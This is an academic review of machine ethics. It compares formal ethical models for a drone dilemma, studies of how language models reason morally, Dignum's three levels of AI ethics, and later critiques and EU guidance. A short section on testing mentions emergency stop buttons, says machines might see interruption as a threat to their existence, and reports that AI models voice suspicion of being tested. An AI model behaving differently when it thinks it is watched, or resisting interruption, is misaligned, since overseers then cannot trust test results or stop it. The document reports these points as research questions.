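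A utilitarian judges decisions by their consequences. In this model, one decision is better than another only if both its good effects and its bad effects are preferable. Without a way to compare people with goods, the model cannot determine whether either decision is acceptable. The researchers therefore rank any fact about people above any fact about goods. Keeping civilians safe is then better than saving the drone, the mission and the factory together, and losing all three is better than harming civilians. This makes interposing acceptable and continuing the mission unacceptable.

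Deontology judges the nature of a decision, whatever its consequences. The researchers label both decisions good, so both are acceptable.

The doctrine of double effect allows harmful side effects if the decision is good or neutral in itself, the harm is not the means to the benefit, and the harm is proportionate to the benefit. Interposing fails the second condition because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Continuing the mission meets that condition because harming the civilians does nothing to save the factory.

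Whether the mission may continue then depends on proportionality. The researchers assume that the harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. They offer two ways to compare sets of effects. One requires each harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit, and saving the factory meets this requirement. The other requires each benefit to have a harm proportionate to it, and this fails because saving the drone has none.

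| Decision | Utilitarianism, with people ranked above goods | Deontology | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpose | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Continue the mission | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how effects are compared |

Changing one human choice can change any of these verdicts. The utilitarian verdict depends on ranking people above goods regardless of scale, so a minor injury to one civilian would outweigh the loss of the whole factory. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that such a ranking can lead to questionable conclusions. The deontological verdict is just the label that the researchers gave each decision. If they had labelled abandoning civilians as bad, continuing the mission would have failed under both deontology and double effect.

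Interposing also fails the double-effect test because the researchers treat the loss of the drone as a harm that the doctrine forbids using as a means. If they had treated it as a mere expense, interposing would have passed all three conditions. They acknowledge this difficulty and ask whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. Bryson would presumably say yes, since she thinks nobody should build a machine to which people owe such protection.

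Under the second way of comparing effects, the decision to continue the mission would pass if the factory were the only benefit. It fails because it also saves the drone, which isn't worth a human injury. An additional benefit therefore makes a permissible decision impermissible, which suggests a flaw in the comparison rule.

The model can also leave a machine with no permissible option. In a variant of the trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Under the researchers' version of double effect, pushing him is unacceptable because his death is the means of saving the others. Doing nothing is also unacceptable, because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved. *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, an earlier workshop paper by Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, had already concluded that one theory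 was not enough, and suggested voting systems as one way to compare the verdicts of several.

They concede that their versions of the theories are their own interpretations, that people choose the sensors and decide which facts matter, and that real effects are often uncertain. They also note that the moral nature of a decision can depend on its setting, since reporting a criminal is different from reporting someone in 1945. They claim only that formal rules make it easier to find the subjective choices. The drone example supports this claim, because a critic who dislikes a verdict can identify the ranking, label or comparison rule behind it and ask who chose it.

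Language models offer no such rule to inspect. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models relied more on duties and fairness when they reasoned before deciding, and more on consequences, such as the number of lives saved, when they decided first and explained afterwards. Another model classified the reasons and agreed fairly well with human readers on a sample. The classification also involves judgement, since it counts saving the vulnerable as a duty, which could also be defended by its consequences. Still, the type of justification changed with the order of the questions, so a language model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its decision, whereas the drone model's explanation is the calculation itself.

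### Testing before an emergency

Arnold and Scheutz start from proposals for an emergency button that would let people interrupt a machine without teaching it to see the interruption as a threat to its existence. They argue that such a button comes too late, because the machine has already gone wrong by the time anyone presses it. They would instead test the machine continually as it operates and try out its decisions in a simulated world, so that people could find and diagnose errors before they caused harm. This is a sensible aim, but it depends on the machine behaving the same way in the simulation as outside it, and Rahwan doubted that auditors could assume this. AI models in 2026 often voice suspicion that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

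### Do the papers assume agreed principles?

Dignum overstates what these papers' authors believe when she remarks that the papers assume shared principles. Bonnemains and his colleagues write that "ethics is not universal" and that judgements of good and bad may depend on what a society accepts. In their 2022 reply, Vamplew and colleagues said that people, including philosophers, disagree about what ethical behaviour is, and that nobody should expect designers to specify the right rewards at the first attempt.

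Disagreement between people is a separate problem from conflict between principles. A patient and a nurse may both value compliance and autonomy and still want different thresholds. The care robot can apply a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either. The drone likewise needs one ranking of people and goods before it takes off, even if its designers know that others would rank them differently.

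Vamplew and colleagues took up this problem in 2024 by proposing a separate utility function for each person affected. The machine would then combine these in a way that favours whoever does worst. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one care plan gives the patient, a relative and the nurse utilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The first plan has the higher average. But if the lowest utility gets a weight of 0.6, the middle one 0.3 and the highest 0.1, the first plan scores 0.39 and the second 0.51, so the machine would choose the second, which is better for the patient.

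This method lets people disagree about compliance and autonomy, but they must still settle who counts as affected and accept a rule for combining their views, including how much extra weight the worst-off person receives. Arnold and Scheutz's proposal similarly requires a standard for deciding whether a machine has passed, because a simulation can show only what the machine would do. Dignum's assumption is therefore more accurate for running such systems than for designing them. People need not share an ethical theory, but somebody has to fix the thresholds, rankings and pass marks before the machine can use them.

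## How the distinction was used and disputed after 2018

A month before the special issue appeared, Dignum and 18 co-authors published *Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?* (Dignum, Baldoni et al., 2018). The paper gave the initial conclusions of a workshop day in October 2017 at PRIMA, a conference on systems of interacting software agents. Its central question was "Can we, and should we, build ethically-aware agents?"

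They were cautious about whether people can build a machine that reasons ethically. A machine chooses only among options its programmers have given it, directly or through training, so they expected it to follow general rules where a person would judge case by case. They also thought that no machine could learn or understand an abstract concept such as dignity for the foreseeable future. Because nobody presumes that a machine is a moral agent, they wanted society to demand proof that it can reason ethically, though they admitted that there was no agreement on what would count as proof.

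Part of this forecast is now out of date, because language models can judge individual dilemmas and give reasons. The demand for proof has held up better, because the reasons a model gives, such as those for the dilemmas used by Samway and colleagues, are weak evidence of how it decided.

The workshop paper has no single answer on whether people should build such agents. Dignum and colleagues expected machines to need explicit ethical reasoning only in special circumstances, such as when a system has to exceed limits people set for it or detects a conflict between principles. Vamplew's care robot would be one such case, because compliance and autonomy conflict. The people who design, deploy and use the machine would remain accountable.

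Some participants had more basic doubts. Matthijs Smakman, who spoke about robot tutors, questioned whether robots need moral concepts. People use ideas such as fairness and obligation partly to motivate one another, and a fully rational robot might need only a concept of what promotes well-being. Gonzalo Génova objected to treating ethics as a code of conduct, whether engineers program the code or a machine infers it from examples. Neither method explains how a machine could recognise a human being as someone worthy of respect.

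### The case against moral machines

Later that month, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), two researchers at Dignum's university, Delft, took a firmer position in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. Aimee van Wynsberghe was also president of the robotics foundation on whose scientific board Dignum sat. The two researchers examined the arguments of machine ethicists, who try to give machines moral reasoning. They announced six arguments but discussed seven: that moral machines are inevitable, would prevent harm, would cope with complexity, would earn public trust, could refuse immoral uses, would reason better than people, and would teach people about morality.

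They answer the first argument by distinguishing between working in a morally charged setting and having a moral role. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator decides what to do. Likewise, nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics. Using more robots in hospitals therefore does not necessarily mean building moral machines.

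van Wynsberghe and Robbins see the prevention of harm as ordinary safety engineering. A lawnmower has a guard and a lift door has a sensor, and calling either of them moral would add nothing. With a robot, the word could also mislead people into believing that the machine cares about them. As for complexity, nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, but this does no harm because the program only plays Go. Engineers can restrict where other unpredictable machines operate.

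The claim that machines would reason better than people about morality assumes a standard of moral truth by which to judge them. Even if people had one, they might lose their own moral skills by handing moral decisions over to machines. The critics also doubt that people would learn about human morality from such machines, because ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason.

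The critique comes closest to Dignum's three levels in its discussion of public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, people must be able to scrutinise how it works. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct, and if it is the development process, it needs standards and certification. Dignum classes codes, standards and certification as ethics for design. The critics thus reject ethics by design but rely on ethics for design to build the trust that moral machines were supposed to create. They end by calling for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study them.

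Poulsen, Anderson and other machine ethicists (2019) published a joint reply, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. The following year, Formosa and Ryan answered the critics on all seven arguments in *Making Moral Machines*. They agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but argue that a merely safe robot, though it would not push anyone into a river, would not pull anyone out. A robotic triage nurse has to weigh one patient's safety against another's, and a care robot that considered only safety would always press patients to take their medicine, even against their wishes. Sometimes the machine can leave the choice to a person, but a car that has to brake in an emergency has no time to do so.

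Engineers cannot confine a driverless car as they can a Go program. Robbins later suggested "enveloping" such machines, as a dishwasher washes dishes inside a closed box. For cars, this would mean special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. The idea resembles the smart highway in *Responsible Autonomy*. Formosa and Ryan object that requiring such zones could make people less safe.

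Formosa and Ryan's reply shows that some machines need a way to trade one value against another. It is less convincing as a case for machines that reason morally. They classify a car as a simple moral agent if it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because this maximises happiness. But engineers would have chosen that rule in advance, and a critic could call the car a safety system with a controversial setting. The medicine example has a different weakness, since a robot can usually call a nurse if a patient refuses a tablet. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, compared the critique with this reply and also rejected the need for moral machines.

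### Responsibility in Dignum's 2019 book

The workshop paper also takes up the three ART principles from *Responsible Autonomy*: accountability, responsibility and transparency. Accountability means that a system can explain and justify its decisions to the people it deals with. Responsibility covers both the system's capability and the role of the people around it. Transparency means that people can describe, inspect and reproduce how a system decides and learns, and can see how its makers manage the data. The paper uses these terms inconsistently. Dignum and colleagues define accountability as something a system needs, but later insist that it must remain with humans. These views are compatible only if accountability means explaining a decision in the first case and answering for it in the second.

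Dignum gave the three principles their own section in her 2019 textbook, which shares the title *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* with her earlier article. The book covers the subjects of the editorial's three levels in separate chapters: one on the design of artificial moral agents and whether AI systems can be ethical, one on design for values, and one on governance and codes of conduct.

Dignum is firmer about responsibility in the book than she was in 2017, when she still treated an artificial moral agent as responsible for its decisions. She now writes that "responsibility can never lie with the AI system", because an artefact is not a responsible actor. She also dismisses proposals to give AI legal personhood, since the companies and people it acts for are already legal persons.

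Dignum wants a chain of responsibility that leads back to people even when nobody could have predicted what the system would do. As in her 2017 example of the self-driving car, the chain can include developers, suppliers, legislators and users, and she admits that dividing responsibility among them is difficult. She compares the algorithm to a recipe for apple pie, whose result also depends on the ingredients and the baker. An AI system's results likewise depend on the data and team members its developers choose.

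On this view, machines may still reason about ethics, but that cannot relieve anyone of responsibility. Ethics by design therefore matters less than the methods and rules that bind people.

### Another meaning of "ethics by design"

"Ethics by design" took on a different meaning in European research funding. At the European Commission's request, Dainow and Brey (2021) wrote *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* as guidance for researchers in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. They use the phrase for a way of working that aims "to incorporate ethical principles into the development process", whereas Dignum's definition refers to a machine's own "ethical reasoning capabilities".

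Dainow and Brey start from six principles: respect for human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability with oversight. They turn these into requirements and assign tasks to six phases of development, from setting objectives to testing. At the start, the team consults the people the system will affect, and it abandons the project if the system's purpose is fundamentally incompatible with the principles. During design, it might add a spoken emergency stop to a voice-controlled machine. The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher, so software that approves personal loans has to explain every decision, while a program that manages appointments can be less transparent. The approach is voluntary, and their document is not official EU guidance.

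Most of this is what Dignum calls ethics in design, because people analyse and evaluate a system's effects. Some of it is closer to ethics for design, such as the advice to give particular staff the authority to enforce ethical decisions.

A reader who confuses the two meanings will expect the wrong things of a system. An appointments program could have ethics by design in Dainow and Brey's sense if its developers consulted patients, checked the data for bias and documented their choices, even though the program can't reason about ethics. A care robot that weighs compliance against autonomy has it in Dignum's sense, even if its makers consulted nobody. The confusion also misdirects criticism, because the case against moral machines hardly applies to the European guidance, which rules out AI that decides fundamental personal matters without human oversight.

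The ambiguity predates the Commission document. At the 2017 workshop, Marlies van Steenbergen had spoken about the ethics of the design process itself, and Raja Chatila had listed responsible development methods alongside moral reasoning by machines. Dignum and colleagues also included in ethics by design any method that guarantees a machine will stay within moral bounds. A fixed speed limit in a car's software could do that without any moral reasoning. The editorial's narrower definition did not settle the usage. *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024), from the European forum AI4People, expressly follows the Commission document and applies the phrase to the design, development and monitoring of AI.

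### What can be traced to the editorial

Dignum is indirectly connected to the European guidance. She was a member of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and Dainow and Brey built on the group's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. But the group had 52 members, and the guidance also drew on two EU research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA. Because the guidance uses "ethics by design" differently from the editorial, the editorial is an unlikely source for the term. Dignum later joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and came to lead the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University. These posts show her standing in the field and fit her emphasis on governance, but a three-page editorial probably doesn't explain why she got them.

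In the Catalan journal Revista IDEES, the philosophers Pak-Hang Wong and Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg built an argument on Dignum's three levels. They ask how people can align AI with a society's values, and use her terms to separate two answers. The first is ethics by design, which they equate with machine ethics. They prefer the second, which combines ethics in design with ethics for design. They call this a distributed ethics of AI because many people and circumstances contribute to what a system does.

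They object that machine ethics takes a truncated view of morality. They draw on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who argued that moral life is more than a series of choices in definable situations and depends on a background of values. In one of their examples, residents report damaged roads through an app, and an algorithm ranks the repairs. If fewer people in poor districts own smartphones, the city receives fewer reports from there, and the ranking favours richer districts. Even an algorithm that reasoned well about the reports it received would miss those that nobody could send. Somebody has to examine how the city uses the app, which is a task for ethics in design.

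The example shows that ethics by design is not enough, but not that machines should do no ethical reasoning. Once the city has found the gap, it could have the algorithm give more weight to reports from poor districts. Wong and Simon treat the approaches as competing answers, although Dignum had presented them as parts of one field. They also omit the word "ethical" when quoting her definition of ethics by design, so it literally covers any reasoning by a machine, but their discussion makes the intended meaning clear.

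Other writers drew on papers from the special issue without using the editorial's scheme. Formosa and Ryan cite Bryson for the view that people should not make machines that could suffer. They answer that babies can suffer too, and that this is a reason to reduce their suffering, not to avoid having children. Their comparison leaves out Bryson's view that engineers can build machines without the capacity to suffer, a choice parents do not have.

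The special issue was also one of several on the subject. The journal *Minds and Machines* had published its own in 2017, after a workshop in New York in July 2016. In *Minds and Machines Special Edition*, the editors Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge introduced four papers that discuss many of the same topics. Kyle Bogosian proposed that a machine unsure which moral theory is correct should decide by a weighted vote among the theories, with more weight for the more credible ones. His proposal is a form of ethics by design, though he did not use the term. Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan considered how to regulate automated traders in financial markets, and Ugo Pagallo discussed legal liability and Japan's special zones for testing robots. Both papers would fit under ethics in design.

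Boddington and colleagues also raised a problem that Dignum's editorial does not address. They suggested that choosing between moral theories might be a political choice between the people who hold them, and that keeping a human in the loop was an alternative to Bogosian's vote. Rahwan addresses the same problem at the scale of a whole society. In the remaining paper, Mario Verdicchio and Deborah Johnson wanted researchers to treat AI as part of a larger system of artefacts, people and social arrangements. They also held researchers partly responsible for how the public understands AI. Dignum would create a separate level for the duties of people who build AI, such as this one.
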